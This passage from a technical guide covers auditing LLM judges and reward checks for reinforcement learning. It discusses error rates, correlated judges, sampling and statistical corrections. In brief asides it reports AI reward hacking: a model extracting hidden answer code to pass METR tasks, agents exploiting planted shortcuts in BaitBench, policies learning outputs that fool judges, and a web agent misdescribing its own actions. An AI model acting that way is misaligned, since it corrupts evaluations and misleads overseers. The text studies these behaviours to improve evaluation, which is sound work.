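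For each disagreement, the auditor records the cause as well as which side was right. If the judge was right, the test may contain a bug or the task description may be ambiguous, and these need different repairs. After repairing a test, the auditor reruns it on all outputs, because the faulty version may also have mislabelled outputs where the judge agreed with it. If many cases remain unclear, the auditor can calculate the judge's error rates twice, first counting those cases as correct judgments and then as errors.

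### Three verdicts on 1,000 programs

Suppose a judge, a set of tests and an expert have each assessed 1,000 coding outputs. The numbers are invented:

| Judge | Tests | Expert | Outputs | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Pass | Good | 410 | Probably sound code |
| Accepts | Pass | Bad | 60 | A fault that both the judge and the tests miss, or a requirement that neither checks |
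| Accepts | Fail | Good | 70 | Tests that are too strict or check something the task didn't ask for |
| Accepts | Fail | Bad | 90 | A judge that is too lenient |
| Rejects | Pass | Good | 40 | A judge that is too strict, perhaps about style |
| Rejects | Pass | Bad | 50 | Gaps in the tests that the judge's verdicts expose |
| Rejects | Fail | Good | 20 | An unusual but valid solution, or a bug that the expert missed |
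| Rejects | Fail | Bad | 260 | Probably faulty code |

If the tests were the only reference, the audit would report 160 false positives and 90 false negatives for the judge. But the expert agrees with the judge on 70 of those false positives and 50 of the false negatives, so the tests are wrong in nearly half of the 250 disagreements. Retraining the judge to match the tests would teach it those errors.

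The 60 bad outputs that both the judge and the tests accept are the hardest to find. An expert who examined only the conflicts would miss them, so the audit sample has to include outputs on which the judge and the tests agree. These 60 also limit how much the team gains by rewarding only outputs that both accept. That rule would reward 470 outputs, 13% of them bad, compared with 24% of the 630 that the judge alone accepts. But it would also reject 130 good outputs, while the judge alone rejects 60.

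In 80 cases the expert disagrees with both the judge and the tests. A majority vote would overrule the expert every time, which would be a mistake wherever the expert has found an input that makes the program fail. A second expert should recheck these cases, starting with the 20 programs that the first expert considered good but the judge and the tests rejected. A likely explanation there is that the first expert missed a bug.

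### AgentRewardBench

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains all three kinds of verdict on web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in a browser. Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks, such as finding a product in an online shop, producing 1,302 recorded runs. Six experts labelled whether each run achieved its goal. A second annotator relabelled GPT-4o's runs on one of the benchmarks and agreed with the first label 89.3% of the time.

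Lù and colleagues compared 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks with the expert labels. Precision is the share of accepted runs that the experts considered successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge or check accepted. In the table, "page text" means a structured text version of the final web page.

| Judge or check | Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
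|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | Depends on the task | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | Page text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Page text | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Page text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% |
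| Llama 3.3 | Page text | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| AER-C, an earlier judge design | Caption of a screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| AER-V, an earlier judge design | Screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | Summary of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

For every 100 successful runs, the rules accept 56, along with about 11 failed runs. GPT-4o with page text accepts 83, along with about 36 failed runs. This judge therefore accepts at least 27 successful runs that the rules reject, and an audit against the rules would count them all as false positives.

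The rule-based checks often rejected a correct answer because of its wording. An agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city could fail by naming Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because the check accepted only the park's name. These errors also changed the ranking of agents. On the WebArena benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o according to the rule-based checks (29.5% against 25.6%), but a lower one according to the experts' labels (33.3% against 42.3%).

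The judges' mistakes had other causes. One agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. Another agent opened a product in the first row of a page and wrote that it was in the second, and the judge accepted this claim. Showing the judge a screenshot helped little. GPT-4o mini's precision was 61.5% with page text, 64.5% with a screenshot and 62.1% with both.

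The experts also recorded whether an agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as ordering extra products. A run can achieve its goal and still include such actions, so a judge may be right to reject it for them while a check is right to accept it for achieving the goal. Judges were poor at detecting side effects. Only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's side-effect warnings matched the experts' labels.

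The expert labels contain errors too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 AgentRewardBench runs labeled successful and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the listing with a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The 30 runs came from a selected group, so the benchmark's overall error rate may differ. A judge that correctly rejected those eight runs would have had lower measured recall.

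### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Asking several more judges helps settle a conflict only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people.

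If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In Kohli's experiment ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

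Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But a 9.1% error rate is far above the 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers, because people disagreed about many of the pairs. But this can't explain the whole result, since the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to four to six independent ones, but comparing the judges with people in this way favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer.

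Newer and more accurate judges can make more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a larger set of pairs, ten judgments from five smaller open-weight models, each given two prompts, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that the 3.5 describes statistical information and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

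When judges share errors, treating their votes as independent can make a chance difference look significant. Hossain and colleagues drew many sets of 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and had ten judges vote on each pair. In 28% of the sets, the difference was significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when they treated each pair as one observation. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of the sets.

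Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, so mixing the two kinds added independent evidence. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, because the open-weight judges were much less accurate.

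Even a different kind of model may make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven sets of graded outputs and checked how three LLM judges had ruled on them. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Human raters had also disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human ratings, so some of Jev's answers may have been defensible. An auditor can use disagreement among judges to choose cases for an expert, but shouldn't treat agreement among them as a substitute for expert review.

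### Estimating error rates without a reference

Latent-class models are meant to estimate judges' error rates without reference labels. They treat the correct label as unknown and infer it, together with each judge's error rates, from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The approach dates to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. The simplest case reverses the earlier calculation for two human raters. If two judges have the same accuracy on both good and bad outputs, make independent errors and do better than chance, then agreement on 82% of the outputs means that each is right 90% of the time. With three judges, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to estimate a separate accuracy for each judge.

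This calculation fails when judges share errors. Suppose three judges all give the same wrong verdict on 20% of the outputs, and on the rest each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Any two of them agree on 20% + 0.8 × 82% = 85.6% of the outputs. Working backward from that agreement rate gives an accuracy of 92%, because the calculation counts the shared errors as evidence that the judges are right.

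Zhang and Martinez found this problem in real data when they applied a latent-class model to repeated verdicts from the same judge. The version that assumes the repeats are independent underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. In a version that also estimates the correlation between repeats, 90% of these intervals contained that value on the balanced set. This version needs at least five verdicts per output and works poorly when the judge accepts good outputs only slightly more often than bad ones.

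Latent-class models can also do worse than a majority vote at combining different judges' labels. In Kohli's main experiment, Dawid and Skene's latent-class model chose the right label for 70.7% of the pairs, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. The model did slightly better than the vote on another dataset.

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that if judges' errors may depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with any share of good outputs from 0% to 100%. Labels from another source can narrow this range. Suppose a panel accepts 60% of outputs, and a labelled sample shows that it accepts at least 90% of good outputs and rejects at least 80% of bad ones. The share of good outputs must then be between (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 50% and 0.60/0.90 = 67%, however the judges' errors depend on one another.

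### How the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimate

An auditor may know the cause of every disagreement and still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long skilled people need to do the task. In some attempts, the model passed a task's automatic scoring by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

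METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR normally counts cheating as failure but considers none of the three estimates robust. The estimates depend on how much cheating METR detected, and METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

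If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model can pass by any means. If it counts as failure, the score measures how often the model solved the task as intended. This can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. When the score is a training reward, a cheating attempt should not earn the reward even if the model could have solved the task honestly, because rewarding cheating would make it more frequent.

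## Choosing the audit sample and correcting for few labels

An expert may need an hour to label one output, and even a small training run scores tens of thousands. So the auditor can label only a few hundred and must estimate the judge's error rates from those. A poor choice of outputs can bias the estimates, and statistical corrections help only when their assumptions match how the auditor drew the sample.

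### Which outputs to label

The outputs should come from the policy the team plans to train, sampled on the training prompts with the settings of the planned run. A judge's accuracy depends on which model produced the output, so labels on another model's outputs may give the wrong error rates.

The auditor should label several outputs per prompt, because GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the responses were good or all were poor. An audit with one output per prompt could not have measured the correlation within prompts.

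Several labels on one prompt give less information about average quality than the same number spread over different prompts. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, four labels on one prompt give about as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.81) = 1.2 labels on separate prompts. In the MBPP audit, Zhang's 95% interval for the share of programs with real bugs was 24 points wide after allowing for similarity between programs from the same task. That is about as precise as an audit of 66 independent programs, whereas the interval would have been less than 4 points wide if all 2,821 programs had been independent.

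The auditor can get such an interval with a bootstrap that resamples prompts. Each repetition draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the labelled outputs for each one, and recalculates the error rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the error rates form the interval.

The auditor should also divide the outputs into groups, called strata, by task type and judge score, and sample from each, because an average can hide a task type on which the judge fails. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 485 benchmark items, with an overall threshold of 75% for choosing the answer labeled better in the benchmark. The judge passed, but on items that require following precise instructions, it chose that answer in only 58 of 154 cases (38%).

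High-scoring outputs deserve more than their share of the labels, because training reinforces whatever flaws they contain. Suppose a judge accepts 2,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the auditor can afford 400 labels:

| | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Labelled | 300 | 100 |
| Good among the labelled | 240 | 10 |
| Outputs that each label represents | 6.7 | 80 |
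| Estimated good outputs | 1,600 | 800 |
| Estimated bad outputs | 400 | 7,200 |

The auditor has to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. The weighted false-positive rate is 400/7,600 = 5.3%. Without weights, the auditor would divide the 60 bad accepted outputs by all 150 bad outputs in the sample and report 40%.

Oversampling accepted outputs narrows the 95% interval for the share of them that are bad to about 16–25%. A simple random sample would contain only about 80 accepted outputs, giving an interval of about 13–30%. However, oversampling makes the false-negative rate less certain. The estimate is 800/2,400 = 33%, but it depends on ten good outputs among 100 rejected ones, so the true rate could be about 20–47%.

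### The bias from examining only disagreements

Showing experts only the outputs on which the judge and the test disagree saves money, but it misses the errors that the two share. Suppose the judge and the test agree on 800 of 1,000 outputs, and an expert reviews the other 200, siding with the test on 140 and the judge on 60. If every agreement is correct, the test is right on 940 outputs (94%) and the judge on 860 (86%). But if both are wrong on 80 of the outputs where they agree, the test's accuracy falls to 86% and the judge's to 78%.

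The test is 8 points more accurate either way, because a shared error lowers both accuracies equally. Labelling only the conflicts can therefore show which is more accurate, but not how accurate either is.

Labelling a random sample of the agreements removes the bias. If the expert checks 100 of the 800 and finds ten errors, the estimate is 80 shared errors among all 800. The 95% interval runs from about 39 to 141, which puts the judge's accuracy between 72% and 82%, allowing only for uncertainty about the agreements. That whole range is below the 86% estimated from the conflicts alone.

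Medical researchers know this shortcut as discrepant analysis. Laboratories compared a new test for an infection with an established one and retested only the samples on which the two disagreed, which tended to make the new test look too accurate. A related problem, verification bias, arises when doctors perform biopsies mainly on patients with a positive scan. They then miss many of the tumours that the scan missed, so the scan appears to detect a larger share than it does. An auditor who labels only accepted outputs makes the same mistake and cannot find any false negatives.

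A sample of difficult cases is still useful if the auditor reports it as one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible test score but fails on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each run had exploited the shortcut and agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs (93.6%).

People labelled 31 runs, which Prasad and colleagues chose mostly because they were difficult or the two judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 23 of these runs, but the human label contradicted them on five of the 23 (22%). Prasad and colleagues say the runs were not a random validation sample and don't use them to estimate the judges' accuracy. The 22% error rate doesn't apply to all 1,177 cases where the judges agreed, because the labelled ones were unusually hard.

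### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the share of good outputs from the share that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 outputs. In a labelled sample, it accepts 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity, or recall) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity).

Accepted outputs consist of good ones that the judge rightly accepts and bad ones that it wrongly accepts. If θ is the share of good outputs and p is the share that the judge accepts, then, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out,

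p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here θ is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, so 50% of the outputs are good. The formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and uses the same two error rates as an illustration. With these rates, the judge's acceptance rate overstates the share of good outputs when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%. A 10-point increase in the share of good outputs raises the acceptance rate by only 6 points.

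The denominator is the Youden index J, and dividing by it also magnifies sampling errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/J². Dividing by a J of 0.6 makes the standard error 1.7 times as large, and dividing by a J of 0.1 makes it ten times as large.

This can make the correction worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose the error rates come from 200 labelled outputs, 100 good and 100 bad. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points. If those 200 outputs were a random sample of the 10,000, the auditor could use the labels alone to estimate that half of the 10,000 are good, with a margin of 7 points. The correction makes more sense when the labelled outputs come from elsewhere, or when the auditor chose equal numbers of good and bad ones.

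In that case the error rates have to be the same in the labelled sample as in the outputs being estimated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled examples to correct a model's decisions on 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It would therefore call about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, and the paper sets the estimate to zero when the model calls a smaller share similar. The paper explicitly assumes that the error rates are constant across all the pairs. If the rates vary by task type, the auditor can estimate them separately for each stratum, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its correction that does this.

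Using one set of error rates to compare two policies is especially risky. Suppose 55% of policy A's outputs and 50% of policy B's are good. The judge accepts 90% of good outputs from either policy, but B's bad outputs are more convincing, so it rejects only 60% of them, compared with 70% of A's. It therefore accepts 63% of A's outputs and 65% of B's. If both results are corrected with A's error rates, B appears to have 58% good outputs, 3 points more than A, when it actually has 5 points fewer.

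### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates how far the judge's average is off and subtracts that error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it works for scores of 0 and 1. With the same judge as before, the steps are:

1. The judge scores all 10,000 outputs and accepts 60%.
2. The auditor draws 200 more outputs at random from the same policy and prompts, and experts find 100 good and 100 bad.
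3. The judge scores those 200 too. It wrongly accepts 30 and wrongly rejects 10, so its acceptance rate in the sample is 20/200 = 10 points too high.
4. The auditor subtracts the 10 points from 60% and estimates that 50% of the outputs are good.

As a formula, the estimate is

average judge score on the unlabelled outputs + average of (label − judge score) on the labelled outputs.

The estimate will be right on average whichever way the judge is biased, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the unlabelled ones. If the auditor oversampled high-scoring outputs, each label needs a weight, as in the earlier example.

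With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than the extra scores remove. The auditor can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the labels. The best weight depends on how strongly scores and labels are correlated, and it makes the estimate at least as precise as the labels alone. In this example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.61, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the corrected estimate alone and 7 for the labels alone.

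### Calibrating the scores

Many judges return a numerical score, and reducing it to accept or reject discards information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) keeps the score and uses a small labelled sample to convert it into an estimate of the output's quality. If labelled outputs with a score of 0.9 have an average quality of 0.6, the method replaces 0.9 with 0.6.

The conversion must never assign lower quality to a higher score. It can also account for response length, because judges often reward length regardless of quality. The auditor averages the converted scores and adds the average remaining error in the labelled sample, as in prediction-powered inference. To calculate an interval, the method refits the conversion in each bootstrap repetition, so the interval also includes uncertainty about the conversion.

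Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, four meant to be helpful and one told to write poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores. The experiment therefore shows how well the method recovers a stronger model's scores, not human judgments. On average, calibration raised the share of policy pairs ranked correctly from 90.9% to 94.4%. Excluding the deliberately poor policy, intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the reference value, while the bootstrap intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

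The most useful part for an audit is checking whether the conversion still works for another policy. The auditor labels about 50 to 200 of that policy's outputs and tests whether the converted scores are right on average. In the experiment, a conversion fitted to one policy passed this test for the three other helpful policies, but it overestimated the quality of the deliberately poor policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a conversion fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan recommend refitting it or refusing to report a quality level.

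Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With 100 labels and the accept-or-reject judge from the earlier example, the average error has a standard error of about 4 points, so the check would detect a 5-point shift only about a quarter of the time. A conversion can also pass because its errors cancel, for example if it overrates essays and underrates code. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately when the audit needs more than an average.

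They also compared their method with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of chatbot responses, for which the judge had a J of about 0.41. Both methods produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should, but the calibrated intervals were one-ninth as wide. That advantage depended on the labelled sample having the same share of wins for each side as the other pairs. When wins for one side made up 30% or 70% of the labelled sample but about 51% of the other pairs, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within about 1 point of the truth on average.

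### When the policy changes

Training can raise the share of good outputs, but it can also teach the policy to write bad outputs that the judge accepts. The table shows how these changes affect the three corrections if the auditor keeps using labels from before training. The judge is the same as in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Calibration here means replacing each verdict with the share of good outputs among the labelled outputs with that verdict.

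| | Before training | Better policy, same error rates | No better, but the judge accepts 50% of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| Truly good | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Calibration | 50% | 61% | 56% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is exact when only the share of good outputs changes, but it does worst when the policy learns to exploit the judge, where it produces a false gain of 17 points. The other two methods underestimate real progress and still show some false progress.

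None of the three can distinguish the last two columns without new labels, because a rising acceptance rate is consistent with both and reward hacking changes the error rates that the old labels measured. The auditor therefore has to draw and label a new sample after the policy changes substantially.

### How many labels are enough

When a judge makes no errors in an audit, the number of cases tested determines how high its true error rate could plausibly be. If a judge wrongly accepts a share x of bad outputs, the probability that it accepts none of n independent ones is (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on x of about 3/n. In one of Usami and colleagues' tests, judges compared an answer with an exact copy of itself 102 times and never preferred either one, so the upper bound on the rate of such preferences is 2.9%.

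For the false-positive rate, n counts only the bad outputs, so the total number of labels can be much larger:

| Bad outputs labelled, none accepted | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate | Random outputs to label if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 150 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5,000 |

If the judge accepts one bad output, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The bounds assume that outputs are independent, so 100 bad outputs from ten prompts support a weaker claim than 100 from separate prompts.

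A judge can get a low false-positive rate by rejecting nearly everything. The judges that never preferred either of two identical answers could also declare ties too often when the answers differed. Under a strict prompt, one of them chose the better answer in only 59% of the pairs, partly because ties counted as failures. The auditor therefore also needs enough good outputs in the sample to estimate the false-negative rate.

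Random samples are also unlikely to contain rare exploits. The worthless patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied were so rare in the unmodified policy's outputs that a random sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of containing one. The auditor has to submit such patterns to the judge deliberately and report the results separately from those for the random sample.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

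Combining a few labels with many judge scores can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce that number by more than half, even with unlimited judge scores.

The number of labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the labels. At best, n labels combined with the judge's scores are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels combined with its scores are at most as precise as 320 labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that are good.

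A judge can agree with most of the labels and still barely reduce the number an auditor needs. Suppose a policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge rejects 50 of the correct answers and accepts 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but its squared correlation with the labels, ρ², is only about 0.20, so using it saves at most a fifth of the labels. The auditor still has to estimate how often the judge is wrong, which is nearly as hard as estimating how often the policy is wrong.

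In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the best possible gain with accept-or-reject scores was less than twofold, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was somewhat larger when judges reported probabilities, and slightly exceeded twofold for another weaker model. The limit applies to random sampling, and stratified sampling may improve on it a little.

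The limit also rises when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the policy, the audit could in principle need only a tenth as many labels. This may be true early in training, when the policy is weak, but the possible savings shrink as the policy catches up with the judge.

Landesberg and Narayan's claim of a 14-fold cost reduction is consistent with this result, because it compares labelling 5% of one policy's outputs with labelling every output of all five policies. Labelling every output would also give more precise estimates. At their prices, adding 200 labels per policy to check the other four would reduce the saving to about 9.5-fold.

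### Correcting an average doesn't correct the rewards

All three corrections estimate how good a policy's outputs are on average. They don't identify which of the accepted outputs are bad, so training on the original scores still reinforces those outputs.

Applying the correction to each reward doesn't help either, because a bad output that the judge accepts keeps the same group-relative advantage. Subtracting 0.10 from every score lowers the group's mean by the same amount, so each score's difference from the mean stays the same. The Rogan-Gladen formula also divides by J, but this scales the differences and the group's standard deviation equally, so J cancels out when GRPO divides one by the other.

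Calibration can change the gap between two outputs' scores, and so the size of their advantages. But calibration that uses only the judge's score cannot rank a good output above a bad one that the judge scored higher. Taking length into account can reverse some of those rankings, but only where the judge's mistake is due to length. Using audit labels to correct the training gradient is a separate technique that requires labels during the run.

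## Which audit numbers bear on training

GRPO compares each output only with other outputs for the same prompt. A judge that gives higher scores on easy prompts can therefore agree well with the reference overall and still score the worse output higher on every prompt. The most common audit figures, overall agreement and overall correlation, do not reveal this problem, so an audit has to report figures that would.

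### Overall and within-prompt correlation

Take an easy prompt and a hard one, with two outputs each:

| | True score | Judge's score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first output | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.71 |
| Easy prompt, second output | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.71 |
| Hard prompt, first output | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.71 |
| Hard prompt, second output | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.71 |

The judge's scores correlate at 0.96 with the true scores because both sets of scores are high on the easy prompt and low on the hard one. But the judge scores the worse output higher on both prompts, so training would make that output more probable.

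To calculate the within-prompt correlation, the auditor subtracts the judge's average score on each prompt from its scores on that prompt, does the same with the reference scores, and correlates the two sets of differences. In the example, the true scores become −0.05 and 0.05 on each prompt and the judge's become 0.05 and −0.05, so the correlation is −1. Like a pooled correlation, percent agreement and Cohen's kappa can mislead if the auditor pools single outputs from all prompts.

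### Picking the best of four outputs

Landesberg tested how much this matters in practice, using the 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts mentioned earlier. Each prompt had four outputs from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each output separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg picked the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. This procedure, best-of-N sampling, doesn't train a model, but like GRPO it depends on how the judge ranks outputs for the same prompt.

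Ranking outputs to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 reported earlier. This follows from the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and the share of variance between prompts, which was 74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores. With the same shares, a judge that could not rank outputs to the same prompt at all would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

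Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best outputs − quality of random picks).

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, so if random picks averaged 0.60 in quality and the best outputs averaged 0.80, its picks would average 0.642. It chose the best output for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

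Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both outputs the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5's scores differed, the better output got the higher one 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%.

A judge also looks better when the audit includes obviously bad outputs. For each prompt, Landesberg had a fifth output from a model told to be unhelpful. Including these outputs raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four. A policy's outputs for the same prompt tend to be similar, so the lower figures are more relevant to training.

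Five other judges scored outputs to a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranked these judges in the same order as recovery did, while within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. Overall correlation may therefore still help to rank judges tested on the same outputs, but it is a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough, because its level depends heavily on the mix of prompts and outputs.

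The closest match to GRPO was a pilot in which all four outputs came from one model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts and used another model's scores as the reference, so the 2.2% is very uncertain. The reference scores in the main test were also only a proxy for quality.

### Scoring outputs separately or in pairs

A judge that gives two outputs the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg showed GPT-5 both outputs at once for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better, allowing it to declare a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs under separate scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When comparing directly, GPT-5 identified the better output in 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores were equal but the reference scores differed.

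Picking the better of two outputs is easier than picking the best of four, and 500 of the pairs contained an obviously bad output. The results for choosing among four outputs conflict. Using the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons and accounted for the tokens they used, pairwise judging did worse than scoring each output separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

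The compute needed for pairwise comparisons is another obstacle in training. Scoring eight outputs separately takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, and with 16 outputs it takes 120. Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

### Pair accuracy, selection error and the signed gap

Accuracy on pairs is the share of pairs that the judge ranks in the right order, and it depends on how the auditor counts ties. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Qwen3-14B tied nearly half of the pairs when it scored each solution separately. Its accuracy is 45.5% if ties count as errors, 69% if they count as half right, and 86% if the auditor drops them.

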